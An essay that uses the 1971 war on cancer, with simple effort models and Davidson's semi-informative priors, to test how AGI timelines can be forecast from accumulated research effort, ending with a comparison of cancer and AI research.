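Harold Varmus, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the first oncogene, told Leaf that cancer is "a very tough set of problems." Experts in 1971 already knew that cancer was many diseases, although this explanation often comes with the claim that people then thought it was one. Some of the public probably did think so. Newsweek reported in February 1971 that cancer was nearly 200 diseases, that specialists expected no "magic bullet," and that no cure was in sight. It also explained that doctors combined drugs because tumors became resistant to single ones. Havas and colleagues note that Peter Armitage and Richard Doll had calculated in 1954 that a cell probably goes through six or seven successive changes before cancer appears.

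The experts therefore knew that cancer was varied and could become resistant, but they seem to have misjudged how much this would matter in the common solid tumors. A small calculation with invented rates shows how easy it was to make that mistake.

Suppose a tumor has a billion cells, and one cell in a million resists a certain drug. The drug leaves 1,000 survivors, and the tumor grows back. Suppose a second drug works differently, and one cell in a million resists it. Only one cell in a trillion resists both, so the chance that the tumor contains such a cell is about one in a thousand, and the two drugs together almost always cure it.

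In a patient with a trillion cancer cells, however, about one cell will resist both drugs. If the cells also mutate more often, so that one in ten thousand resists each drug, about 10,000 cells will survive the combination. If one mutation protects a cell against both drugs, the second drug adds almost nothing. A method can therefore work well against one cancer and fail against another that differs only in size and mutation rate. Doctors who had just seen combinations succeed could not easily tell how far that success would extend.

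Imatinib's success may have been misleading in a similar way. Leaf points out that a single mutation drives chronic myeloid leukemia, while most common cancers may have five to ten things going wrong. Even in this simple leukemia, some patients' cells mutate and become resistant to the drug.

The slow progress after scientists came to understand cancer better suggests that the problem was harder, not just poorly understood. Varmus said in 2004 that in 30 years people had gone from almost complete ignorance of how cancer arises to being "pretty damn knowledgeable." If ignorance had been the only obstacle, cures for the common cancers should have followed fairly soon. Instead the death rate kept falling by about 1.5 percent a year. In a 2014 essay quoted by Mirzayans and Murray, Robert Weinberg, who discovered the first human oncogene, wrote that the field had "come full circle." He recalled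 that between 1980 and 2000 biologists had hoped a few simple principles would explain cancer, but by 2014 they were again collecting more data than they could interpret.

That is evidence for a harder problem, but it isn't decisive. Five-year survival for cancers that have spread to distant organs has doubled since the mid-1990s, and some of that gain came from drugs that depend on the new biology.

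The chemist Christopher Gerry takes the idea furthest in Genetic Literacy Project's *There's a reason we haven't cured cancer*, where he suspects that a universal cure may not exist. He may well be right that no single drug will cure every cancer, but doctors could still end cancer as a major killer with a hundred different treatments.

### Money for the wrong research

John Bailar thought the program should have put prevention first. In 1997 he called for moving two thirds of the money to prevention, though he admitted to The Cancer Letter that this was a "rubber number." Barbara Rimer, who chaired the NCI's advisory board and ran cancer control research herself, told the newsletter that fixed percentages for prevention and treatment were overly simplistic. The imbalance was large at the beginning. According to Bunk, the NCI proposed spending 7.4 percent of its funds on cancer control in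 1975.

Bailar opposed expanding some forms of early detection. In *John Bailar's Righteous Attack on the "War on Cancer"*, Lerner describes his fight against a mass breast screening program whose defenders classed 80 percent of women as high-risk, a classification Bailar called "mathematically absurd."

He was largely right about where the gains would come from, since the decline in smoking has averted more cancer deaths than anything else. But doctors already knew in 1971 that smoking killed people, and more research was not what smokers most needed. Ending smoking and screening everyone eligible would also reduce today's cancer deaths by only about a third. Neglect of prevention can therefore explain many avoidable deaths, but not why doctors still cannot cure most people whose cancer has spread.

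Clifton Leaf, a journalist at Fortune, blamed the habits of researchers. He had survived Hodgkin's disease as a teenager thanks to an NCI trial. In 2004, after three months of interviews with cancer specialists, he reported that the grant system rewarded narrow, safe studies. Metastasis causes about 90 percent of cancer deaths, but by Fortune's count less than half a percent of NCI study proposals since 1972 had focused mainly on it. Of the nearly 8,900 proposals the institute funded in 2003, 92 percent did not mention the word "metastasis". Researchers also relied on mice implanted with human tumor cells, although drugs that cured such mice usually failed in people. Scientific American's 2013 *Book Review* of his later book says he held the Act itself responsible for this culture.

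Counting words exaggerates the neglect, because a study of how cells move or stick together can help explain metastasis without naming it. A bigger problem for Leaf's argument is that many of his own sources described a lack of knowledge. Weinberg said that the mouse models "stink," but also that nobody had anything to replace them with. Bruce Johnson, a lung cancer specialist, told Leaf, "We have a shortage of good ideas that are likely to work." Better incentives might have put more people on these problems, but could not have given them a reliable model of a human tumor.

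Drug companies did not depend on NCI grants, and a company that cured lung cancer would have made a fortune. Yet they used the same mice and mostly failed too. This makes it hard to put most of the blame on academic culture, though the evidence is modest because companies have bad incentives of their own, such as a preference for short trials.

Georg Weber thinks cancer research is badly organized and should copy the Manhattan Project, the wartime radar laboratory at MIT, NASA and the Human Genome Project, all of which had strict missions and tight schedules. The NCI tried something similar with its Virus Cancer Program, and outside reviewers found that insiders were handing out contracts to one another. A better-run program might have avoided that. But the people in charge of Weber's examples also had a fairly good idea of what they needed to build. Physicists produced an atomic bomb less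 than seven years after the discovery of fission, which shows that a crash program can follow closely behind basic science. However, they knew from fission how a bomb could work, and no discovery before 1971 gave cancer researchers a comparable understanding of how to cure cancer.

These critics also differ on where the money should have gone. Bailar favored prevention, Leaf wanted more cooperation on big questions, and Weber wanted large missions alongside more grants for scientists outside the main cancer centers. Havas and colleagues regret that research on aging was never central. Some of them may be right, but anyone choosing among their proposals in 1971 would have had to guess.

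### Only the date was wrong

Vincent DeVita, one of the doctors who treated William Gray, told AARP that he was skeptical when Nixon launched the campaign but later changed his mind. "Money does buy ideas when you put brilliant scientists to work," he said, and he now considers the death of cancer inevitable. In his 2015 book he wrote that "we have the tools to eradicate cancer," according to The ASCO Post's *A Pioneering Oncologist's Roadmap Forward*. He thinks regulation holds doctors back. Future of Capitalism's *Regulation and Cancer* (2015) quotes him as calling the regulatory environment, not the science, "the rate-limiting step."

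DeVita's view of regulation deserves to be taken seriously, because the drug combination he helped develop turned an almost always fatal disease into one that many patients survive. But sotorasib and daraxonrasib each got through trials and review in only three or four years, and neither is a cure, which suggests that regulation is not the main obstacle. Rick Pazdur, who oversaw cancer drugs at the FDA, told Leaf that the main problem was drugs that barely worked: "It's efficacy, stupid." He was defending his own agency, but the trial results mostly support his claim.

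A promise without a date is also hard to test, and the versions with dates have failed. In 1971 Frank Rauscher, soon to be the NCI's director, told Newsweek that cutting cancer mortality by a third by 1980 and by two thirds by 2000 was a "very real" target. The age-adjusted death rate was higher in 1980 than in 1971, and about the same around 2000 as in 1970. Andrew von Eschenbach, who promised an end to cancer deaths by 2015, says in *The National Cancer Act of 1971* that "cure" was "a political word." He now prefers to speak of eliminating cancer as a threat to life.

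DeVita may be right that doctors will eventually cure cancer, but saying that only the date was wrong does not explain the delay. Whoever set the date must have misjudged either how much work a cure would take or how much the money would speed up that work.

### How much work the deadline implied

A simple model can separate these two mistakes. Let W be the work required for a cure, counted in years at the 1971 level of effort. Let E be yearly effort as a multiple of the 1971 level, and assume that it stays constant. Let λ be the returns to effort: at λ = 1, double the effort gives double the speed, and at λ = 0 the extra effort achieves nothing. The time to the goal, T, is then

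T = W / E^λ

The goal here is the end of cancer as a major cause of death. Adjusted for inflation, the NCI's budget leveled off at about 2.3 times the 1971 figure. If that budget was enough for a cure in five years, with λ = 1, then W was 5 × 2.3, or 11.5 years of work.

Suppose the advocates were right that a cure was 11.5 years away at the 1971 pace, but overestimated how much the new money would speed up research. With λ at 0.5, research goes only about 1.5 times as fast as in 1971, and the cure arrives in 7.6 years. With λ at 0, the new money has no effect, but research continues at the 1971 pace and still produces the cure in 11.5 years. The last column of the table shows how large W must be if nearly 55 years at 2.3 times the 1971 effort have not been enough.

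| Returns to effort (λ) | Years to a cure if W = 11.5 | Date of the cure | Smallest W that fits no cure by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | End of 1976 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 7.6 | Mid-1979 | 83 |
| 0.4 | 8.2 | Early 1980 | 76 |
| 0 | 11.5 | Mid-1983 | 55 |

Wasted money can therefore explain a delay until 1983, but not until 2026. If W is 11.5, the extra money could explain the whole delay only if it had slowed research to about a fifth of its 1971 pace. Leaf charges that the Act damaged the research culture, but the damage would have to be that severe, and the study of NIH grants that narrowly qualified for funding is evidence against this, with returns of roughly 0.4. So the advocates must have badly underestimated the work required.

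This conclusion holds under most changes to the assumptions. The budget took several years to reach its peak, and by the end of fiscal 1976 the NCI had received only about ten years' worth of money at the old rate. That lowers the implied W to 10 and makes the estimate look worse. An advocate might have counted on $1 billion a year from the start, the most that the Panel of Consultants requested for 1976. W would then be about 21 years, and the cure would have arrived in about 1993 even if the extra money had no effect. The Cancer Letter reported that NCI officials said in the 1970s that a new treatment needed at least 10 to 12 years to show up in national death rates. Even with that delay, the cure should have shown up in the death rate by about 2005.

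The original estimate would be defensible if someone had believed that a coordinated campaign would achieve things scattered laboratories never could, and so speed up research by more than the budget grew. W could then have been large, and the failure could lie in the campaign. But 2.3 times the effort would have had to make research about 11 times as fast, which means a λ of 2.9. Farber did stress planning as well as money, but nobody seems to have claimed a gain of that size.

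The $10 billion forecast that Senator Yarborough remembered is harder to reject than the 1976 deadline. It corresponds to 43 years of work at the 1971 rate. If all the extra money had been useless, the work would have ended around 2014 and the death rate might only now be showing the result, so a defender of the forecast could still blame waste. If λ was 0.4, however, the NCI's actual budgets would have completed 43 years of work by about 2002, and deaths should have fallen steeply by 2014. The forecast was probably too low as well, but that conclusion depends on the value of λ, which hardly affects the case against the 1976 deadline.

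### Slow steps or simply more work

A missed deadline can show that W was too small, but not whether more money could have made up the difference. The next table compares three invented versions of cancer research. In each, a country that spends 2.3 times the 1971 amount reaches the goal after 60 years.

| Yearly effort, relative to 1971 | 138 years of work, λ = 1 | 91 years of work, λ = 0.5 | 50 years of serial steps, plus 23 years of other work with λ = 1 |
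|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 91 | 73 |
| 2.3 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 14 | 29 | 52 |
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 50 |

The American experience resembles only the second row, where all three versions match. Budgets changed over the decades, but the death rate responds too slowly, and depends on too many other things, to show which version is closest to the truth.

The histories of individual drugs give a better idea of how much of the work had to be done in sequence. The times from first clue to approval for imatinib, sotorasib, ipilimumab and the HPV vaccine add up to 127 years. In every case the steps had to happen in a fixed order, but that order did not determine how long each step took.

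Trials and review are the clearest serial time, and took 25 of the 127 years, about a fifth. Researchers on imatinib also lacked a necessary tool for 22 years, until the cloning work of 1982, and those on KRAS lacked one for 18 years, until the screening method of 2000. Adding these 40 years brings the serial share to about half.

That upper figure is generous, because people were doing useful work during those years, and more money for basic biology might have produced the tools sooner. If between a fifth and a half of the time was serial, the average wait between the first clue and an approved product would have been 6 to 16 years even with unlimited money. An approved drug takes another 10 to 12 years to affect the death rate, so one whose first clue appeared in 1971 would have affected national figures between about 1987 and 1999.

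So no budget could have made such a drug visibly reduce cancer deaths by 1976. But the steps that one drug must go through in sequence take too little time to explain why cancer is still a leading cause of death in 2026. Either the total amount of work must be very large, or many of these sequences must follow one another, and both seem likely. When a tumor becomes resistant to one drug, researchers often have to study how it did so before they can design the next, and they can learn this only by treating patients and waiting. Testing prevention can take even longer. Havas and colleagues cite an estimate that healthy bowel tissue takes about 28 years to turn into cancer, so a trial that started with healthy people could last for decades.

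### When immature and harder mean the same thing

Immature science and a harder problem both make W larger in the model. Learning how a normal gene becomes an oncogene is part of the work required for many cures, whether one calls it missing background knowledge or part of the problem. Spiegelman, looking ahead in 1971, and Varmus, looking back in 2004, were largely describing the same decades of unfinished biology.

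The two explanations still differ in what people could have known beforehand. Several people knew that the science was immature. Spiegelman and the leaders of the NIH said openly that basic knowledge was missing, so the advocates had reason to raise their estimate, even if nobody could say by how much. The variety within solid tumors was harder to foresee, because scientists could measure it properly only after they had learned to read a tumor's genes.

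If cancer research lacked only a fundamental theory, progress should speed up sharply once someone finds one. If the problem itself is hard, better knowledge will bring steady gains and new complications. So far the record looks more like steady gains. Casadevall and Fang asked in 2016 whether the field was ready for a moonshot and answered, "Perhaps." Immature science explains the failure to find a cure by 1976 well enough, but after another fifty years of research, the difficulty of the problem better explains why people still die of cancer.

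We can't tell from either explanation how much work is left, and the missed deadline sets no maximum for W. If the extra money achieved nothing, W is at least 55 years at the 1971 rate. If each extra dollar achieved as much as the original ones, the minimum is about 170 years, because the NCI's budget later grew well beyond 2.3 times its 1971 level.

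## Forecasting AGI from accumulated effort, tested on cancer

Someone who doesn't know how much work a goal requires can still make a forecast by treating a very wide range of answers as possible and lowering the odds of success each time more effort fails. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this approach to AGI. Tom Davidson wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how many people worked on AI, how much computing power they used, and that they still had not built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to AGI arriving by a given year.

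The campaigners of 1971 could have asked the same about cancer. They knew how long the NCI had existed, how much it had spent, and that no one had found a cure. Applying Davidson's rule to those facts gives the forecast they could have made.

### How failures lower the forecast

The rule treats each unit of time or effort as a *forecasting trial*, and assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied this problem by asking how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has always risen before. If every chance from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely at the start, then after n failures the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. AI researchers had failed for 64 years by 2020, so the chance of AGI in the following year would be 1 in 66. The chance over the 16 years to the end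 of 2036 would be 20 percent.

Davidson rejects this answer because the same calculation, made in 1956, gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people knew that in 1956. He therefore lets the forecaster choose the *first-trial probability*, written here as 1/X. After n failures, the chance that the next forecasting trial succeeds is

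1 / (X + n/v)

The number v determines how stubborn the forecaster is. Davidson calls it the number of "virtual successes," because the formula works as if the forecaster had already seen that many successes before starting to count. Suppose the chance starts at 1 in 100 and 50 attempts fail. With v at 1, the chance drops to 1 in 150. With v at 10 it barely moves, to 1 in 105, and with v at 0.1 it collapses to 1 in 600. Davidson finds the first of these the most reasonable and mostly uses v = 1. The chance of success within the next m forecasting trials is then

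m / (X + n + m − 1)

His central choice for X is 300, which implies even odds of AGI within the first 299 years of research. After 64 years of research without AGI, the chance of reaching it in the next 16 years, by 2036, is 16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2 percent.

The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that anyone who uses this rule and thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 must have thought it would be extremely hard before the research began.

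### The forecast of 2021

A calendar year is a crude unit because a year in which ten people worked on AI counts as much as one in which ten thousand did. Davidson's second unit is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. To set the first-trial probability for this unit, he assumes that in an ordinary field this total grows by 4.3 percent a year, the average growth of the American research effort from 1930 to 2014. In such a field, both units should give the same forecast.

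AI was growing faster than that, by about 11 percent a year on his preferred estimate, so each calendar year counted as about 2.5 ordinary years of research. The 64 years of failure become 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8 percent. Fast growth adds both past failures and future chances, but the failures matter less because the forecaster already expected a long wait.

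The third unit is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. That computing power was growing even faster, because computers were getting cheaper and companies were spending more on them. Davidson estimated that it takes about five doublings of computing power to match one doubling of total research. He based this partly on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years.

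| Unit for each forecasting trial | AGI by 2036, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Growth in computing power alone brings the central figure in the last row to only about 10 percent. Davidson raised it to 15 percent after considering how much computation a human brain does and how much animal nervous systems did during evolution. Some of these calculations count failures only from when computers rivaled the brain, so they ignore most of AI's history. They also include guesses about how much work AGI requires, which the rest of the method avoids. Nobody in 1971 had a similar basis for estimating how much work a cancer cure would require.

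Davidson averaged the estimates from the three units, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

Davidson's assumption about training spending soon looked too cautious. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest system when he made the calculation, cost about $4.6 million to train. His cautious scenario had the largest training run reaching $100 million by 2036, and his central one $1 billion. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending passed the cautious figure 13 years early. Growth in the number of researchers is harder to check, because the estimates Davidson found in 2021 ranged from 3 to 21 percent a year.

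Nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, at least by Davidson's definition, which also requires the software to cost no more than a person would. He had calculated that, in that case, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 should drop from 8 to 4.6 percent, partly because fewer years remain and partly because five more years have passed without AGI. But 4.6 percent would be a poor overall forecast in 2026, because the rule deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, and they can do far more now than in 2021. Davidson presented his figures as a starting point and advised readers to rely on them less if they trusted other, more direct evidence.

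### A cure for cancer by the calendar

For cancer, the count can begin in 1937, when Congress created the NCI, which gives 34 years of failure by 1971. Success again means the end of cancer as a major cause of death. If X is 300, the chance of success by 1976 is 5 / (300 + 34 + 5 − 1), or 1.5 percent.

| First-trial probability | Cancer cure by 1976 | Cancer cure by 2026 | AGI by 2036, for comparison |
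|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 5.7% | 40% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 3.6% | 29% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1.5% | 14% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.5% | 5% | 1.5% |

A senator with this table in 1970 would probably not have voted for a resolution to conquer cancer by 1976. The long-range forecasts also look acceptable, because even a forecaster who started at 1 in 50, the highest value Davidson thinks anyone could easily defend, would have given better than even odds that cancer would still be a major killer in 2026.

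The figures for 1976 are still too high. The rule gives 1972 a slightly better chance than any later year, but a drug whose first clue appeared in 1971 could not have shown up in national death rates before about 1987. Ruling out success before then, much as Davidson ruled out AGI before 2025, lowers the forecast for 2026 from 14 to 10 percent if X is 300, and from 40 to 28 percent if X is 50.

The rule also treats cancer as a single problem. Davidson considers goals with several independent parts. Starting from Laplace's 50 percent for each part, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 percent if one part remains unfinished, 4 percent if two do and 0.8 percent if three do. He doesn't use the lower figures in his forecast because he assumes nothing about how many parts of AGI remain. In 1971, though, people knew that cancers of the lung, breast and colon were all still killing people. If each had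 a first-trial probability of 1 in 50 and was independent of the others, the chance of solving all three by 2026 would be 6 percent instead of 40. That is probably too low, since a discovery about one cancer often helps with another.

The good results in the table depend heavily on the choice of X, and Davidson chose his range in 2021, when he could have known that cancer was still a major killer. The advocates' models were the atomic bomb and the moon landing, which had taken about seven and eight years. Someone who took these as typical might have set X at 10. If that person also thought serious work on a cure was just beginning, and so ignored the 34 earlier years, the rule would have given a 36 percent chance of a cure by 1976 and 86 percent by 2026. The same formula can therefore produce the advocates' optimism or their critics' doubts. A low first-trial probability protects a forecaster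 from overconfidence, and that probability has to come from comparison with other projects.

### A cure for cancer by the dollar

The advocates' main argument was about money, so a fairer test counts money instead of years. The NCI's accumulated spending can replace Davidson's researcher-years, and each 1 percent increase in that spending then counts as one forecasting trial.

By the end of fiscal 1971, the NCI had received a total of about $2.9 billion in 1971 dollars. Five years later, the total was 1.8 times as large, at about $5.3 billion. If the budget had stayed at its 1971 level, the total would have grown only 1.4-fold. In an ordinary field growing by 4.3 percent a year, a 1.8-fold increase takes about 14 years and a 1.4-fold increase about 8. The surge therefore fitted about 14 ordinary years of research into five years, compared with about 8 under a flat budget.

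Measuring effort in money also changes the number of past failures to count. The NCI's first appropriation, $400,000, was worth about $1.1 million in 1971 dollars. An ordinary field would have taken 186 years to grow from that amount to $2.9 billion, so by this measure the institute had already accumulated 186 ordinary years of failure by 1971.

| | Growth of total spending since 1971 | In ordinary years | Chance of a cure, X = 300 | Chance of a cure, X = 50 |
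|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1976, flat budget | 1.4-fold | 8 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| By 1976, actual budget | 1.8-fold | 14 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| By 2026, flat budget | 5.4-fold | 40 | 8% | 15% |
| By 2026, actual budget | 15-fold | 64 | 12% | 21% |

The surge raises the forecast for 1976 only from 1.6 to 2.9 percent, so even a forecaster who believed that money speeds up research would have expected the campaign to miss its deadline. If the ordinary growth rate is 8.6 percent, a rate Davidson also tried, the forecast with the surge is 1.8 percent.

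The least certain input is the number of past failures. Universities and charities were studying cancer before 1937, and counting their work would make the later growth look smaller. But even if the forecaster ignores every failure before 1971, the chance of a cure by 1976 with the surge is only 4.6 percent if X is 300, and 23 percent if X is 50. Davidson found the same sensitivity for AGI. Combining a high first-trial probability with a late starting date of 2000 raised his researcher-year forecast for 2036 from 15 to 25 percent.

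### Why each extra dollar counts for less

Counting percentage increases means later dollars matter less than earlier ones. Doubling everything the NCI had ever received would have taken about another million dollars in 1938, but $2.9 billion in 1971.

Davidson takes this from an economic model of research by Charles Jones:

speed of progress = δ × L × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new work. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, the remaining discoveries are harder to make. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate. Jones inferred that φ must be less than 1, because otherwise the growth rate should have kept rising.

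If φ is below 1, the level of technology is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is all the research done so far. Each 1 percent increase in R then raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, which is about 2 percent if φ is 0.5. Davidson also assumes that each 1 percent improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI, so each 1 percent increase in total research is equally likely to produce it too. This second assumption is harder to justify, but it lets him be unsure whether AGI will take ten times as much research as people have done so far or a thousand times as much.

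The table shows how strong the effect is. In the five years to 1976, the NCI received about twice what a flat budget would have given it, and this produced 1.8 times as many forecasting trials. Over the 55 years to 2026, it received about three times what a flat budget would have given it, but this produced only 1.6 times as many trials. Lowering these forecasts again because a bigger budget pays for weaker projects may count part of the same loss twice. Some extra reduction could still be fair, because a sudden surge probably crowds laboratories more than steady growth does.

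The rule would have done worse on cancer if it had ignored diminishing returns. Suppose each year of work at the 1971 level of spending counts as one forecasting trial, however large the total has become. The NCI had done about 12 such years of work by 1971 and has done roughly 170 since. The forecast chance of a cure by 2026 would then have been 35 percent with X at 300 and 74 percent with X at 50. Davidson considered a similar unit for AI, one researcher-year per trial, but rejected it before looking at any other field. When the number of researchers grows exponentially, this unit puts most of the probability in a few decades. It also gives the next year the same chance of success after a thousand years of failure as before.

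### A list of successes

Davidson based his first-trial probability on four comparisons. One was with mathematical conjectures, of which people resolve about 1 in 170 each year. Another was with inventions that transformed work and society, which are so rare that he thought the yearly chance of AGI should be below 1 in 130. In the third, he estimated that scientists were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and reasoned that a yearly chance above 1 in 100 for each would imply too many revolutions per decade. He gave the most weight to the fourth comparison, with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.

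*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to Davidson's report, lists scientific and engineering achievements, including the atomic bomb, the periodic table, the main classes of antibiotics and the spread of steam power in the United States. The listed achievements took an average of 78 years. Taken at face value, this average suggests a first-trial probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50.

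Everything on the list succeeded. Davidson acknowledges this selection bias and corrects for it by dividing his conservative estimate by three, to get 1 in 300. He gives no calculation for the three, but it can be compared with the dates on the list, which show 11 achievements in about 860 years of work, or one per 78 years. Reducing that rate to a third would take another 1,720 years of work without a success. The cancer program has run for 89 years, since 1937, so Davidson's correction is equivalent to adding about 19 failed programs of that length.

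Adding cancer alone changes the rate from one success per 78 years to one per 86. Also adding two other famous disappointments, fusion power (pursued since the early 1950s) and an HIV vaccine (sought since 1984), changes it to one per 97. That is still far above 1 in 300, so Davidson's correction already allows for many more failures than the obvious ones. No one knows whether 19 is enough, because failed projects often end quietly when the money runs out, which makes them harder to list than successful ones.

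The answer also depends on which efforts count as serious. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested comparing AGI with ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Adding fifteen centuries of alchemy to the original list would lower the rate to one success per 215 years. Davidson would leave alchemy out because it was not a modern research field, and he argues that researchers in modern fields tend to give up on hopeless goals. A field that keeps going for decades is therefore more likely to be on a promising track. Cancer research is a partial exception. It would have continued even with no cure in sight, because the disease kills so many people and limited advances are worth having.

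A deeper problem is that most of the list's endpoints were chosen in hindsight. The steam engine's endpoint is 1860, when steam supplied 80 percent of American power, but nobody building a steam engine in 1712 was aiming for that. The entry for antibiotics ends in 1962, when scientists had found most of the classes that doctors use today, although infections were still killing people. By that standard, cancer research could go on the list as a success for its results in childhood leukemia. Cancer counts as a failure only because the advocates said beforehand that they would conquer the disease as a whole. AI researchers also named their goal in advance, so cancer is a better comparison for AGI than most of the achievements on the list.

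### How far one case can move the forecast

The lack of a cure does not prove a 14 percent forecast wrong, but the record since 1937 can still favor whichever first-trial probability made that outcome more likely. The probability of 89 years without a cure is 92 percent if the yearly chance starts at 1 in 1000, and 53 percent if it starts at 1 in 100. Someone who began equally confident in the two starting values should now assign about 64 percent to the lower one and 36 percent to the higher.

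Davidson made the same kind of adjustment for AI's own history. Starting with equal confidence in 1 in 100 and 1 in 1000, he found that the 64 years without AGI lower the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from 5.2 to 4.4 percent. Adding the cancer record lowers it to 3.5 percent. This assumes that AGI and a cancer cure are equally hard, so that the evidence from cancer applies fully to AGI. Most people would give the comparison less weight, and the forecast would then fall by less than one percentage point.

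Even that small reduction may be too large, because cancer was not a random choice. People discuss the war on cancer as a warning because it failed, just as they remember the moon landing because it succeeded. Adding famous failures to a list of famous successes may balance the list, but forecasters still won't know how often such projects work.

As a better test, Davidson proposed finding out what people in 1920 expected to be the great technologies of the century and checking how well his rule would have predicted them. The list would have to come from what people wrote at the time, so that failures were as likely to be included as successes. Cancer could be one entry among many. If the list had twenty goals and the rule gave each a 14 percent chance of success, about three should have succeeded. If the goals were independent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of no successes, so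 that result would be only mildly surprising. Ten successes would show that the rule was much too pessimistic.

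## Where AI research resembles cancer research and where it does not

How much the cancer record should lower a forecast for AGI depends on whether the same obstacles slow both fields. Some obstacles to cancer research clearly don't slow AI research in the same way. AI researchers rarely wait years for an experiment to finish, and much of their work runs on computers, which a company can buy faster than it can train scientists. But in both fields, people define the goal in different ways and track progress with figures that can improve faster than the results they want.

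| | Cancer research | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one experiment | Often three years or more for a clinical trial | Usually days or weeks, sometimes months |
| Object of study | A natural disease that varies and evolves | Software that engineers can copy, alter and restart |
| Signs of progress before the goal | Survival, tumor shrinkage, death rates | Scores on tests, length of tasks completed |
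| Main input besides people | Patients, animals, equipment | Computing power |
| Definition of success | Several meanings of "cure" | Several meanings of "AGI" |
| Use of the product in further research | Rare | Common and growing |

### Experiments on something people built

*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three successive models between July and October 2026. By comparison, the main trial of ipilimumab took four years just to enroll its patients. Speed matters most when one step has to follow another. Ten steps in a row take 30 years if each needs a three-year trial, but less than a year if each needs a month of computing.

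AI researchers also have more control over the systems they study. They can copy a model, change one thing and run both versions on the same problems. A doctor can't copy a patient, and a tumor evolves during treatment. But AI researchers don't necessarily understand the models they build. They choose the data and the training method, and training then sets billions of internal numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Much of the progress comes from trial and error, as it did in the early years of chemotherapy.

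Computing power has no close equivalent in cancer research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how AI companies use it. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The NCI's budget grew 2.3-fold after inflation over the whole surge from 1971 to 1977, so AI companies have been expanding by about that much every year.

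This makes the cancer record less informative about AI than it looks. When effort rises to 2.3 times its old level, serial steps and a large amount of parallel work can cause the same delay. The delays would differ at much higher levels of effort, but the NCI never reached those levels, so we can't infer from its history which of the two would slow AI progress.

AGI is at least as vague a goal as a cure for cancer. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of recent forecasts, says that people who argue about dates are often talking about different events. Some mean software that can fully automate AI research, and others mean software that can do every task people do on a computer. A company could reach one years before the other. Cancer research has a clearer measure of progress, because statisticians can count deaths.

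### Ideas that have to come in order

AGI may require several new ideas about how intelligence works, each building on the one before. If so, fast experiments help less than they seem to, because progress is limited by how quickly researchers understand something new. Adding researchers may not help much either, since many of them will study the same popular methods, and nobody can develop an idea before the ones it depends on exist. An effort-indexed forecast would then be based on the wrong input. Researchers on imatinib were held up by a missing earlier advance when they waited 22 years for gene cloning, which grew out of work on bacteria.

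The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, whereas nobody in 1971 had seen a treatment that worked on every cancer. People who expect AGI soon also argue that trial and error can produce it, because evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of how it works. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so the brain is poor evidence about how much research AGI will take.

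A better reply is that AI has kept improving without a fundamentally new idea. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 AGI forecast, which was based on an estimate of how much computing power AGI would need. One critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected a new paradigm to make such calculations irrelevant, though he thought it would bring AGI sooner. No such paradigm had appeared by 2026. The largest change in method came around 2024, when companies began letting models use more computing power while answering.

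That is evidence against the view that progress was about to stall for lack of ideas, but it doesn't show that current methods will reach AGI. Drug combinations also kept getting better against childhood leukemia, but they did far less for lung cancer. Ramez Naam, a futurist who is otherwise optimistic about technology, notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that even the best models need much more training data than people do and struggle to learn from experience. He doubts that AI will improve itself to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

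The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI research needs fewer breakthroughs than people assume. In his view, it resembles the kind of mathematics AI is already good at, where persistence and many attempts turn up results that people had overlooked. If he is right, AI can do much of the missing work, and the order in which ideas arrive matters less.

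### Benchmarks and survival rates

AI researchers measure progress with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a *time horizon*. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long the tasks a model completes at a given success rate take those people. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about three hours at 80 percent success.

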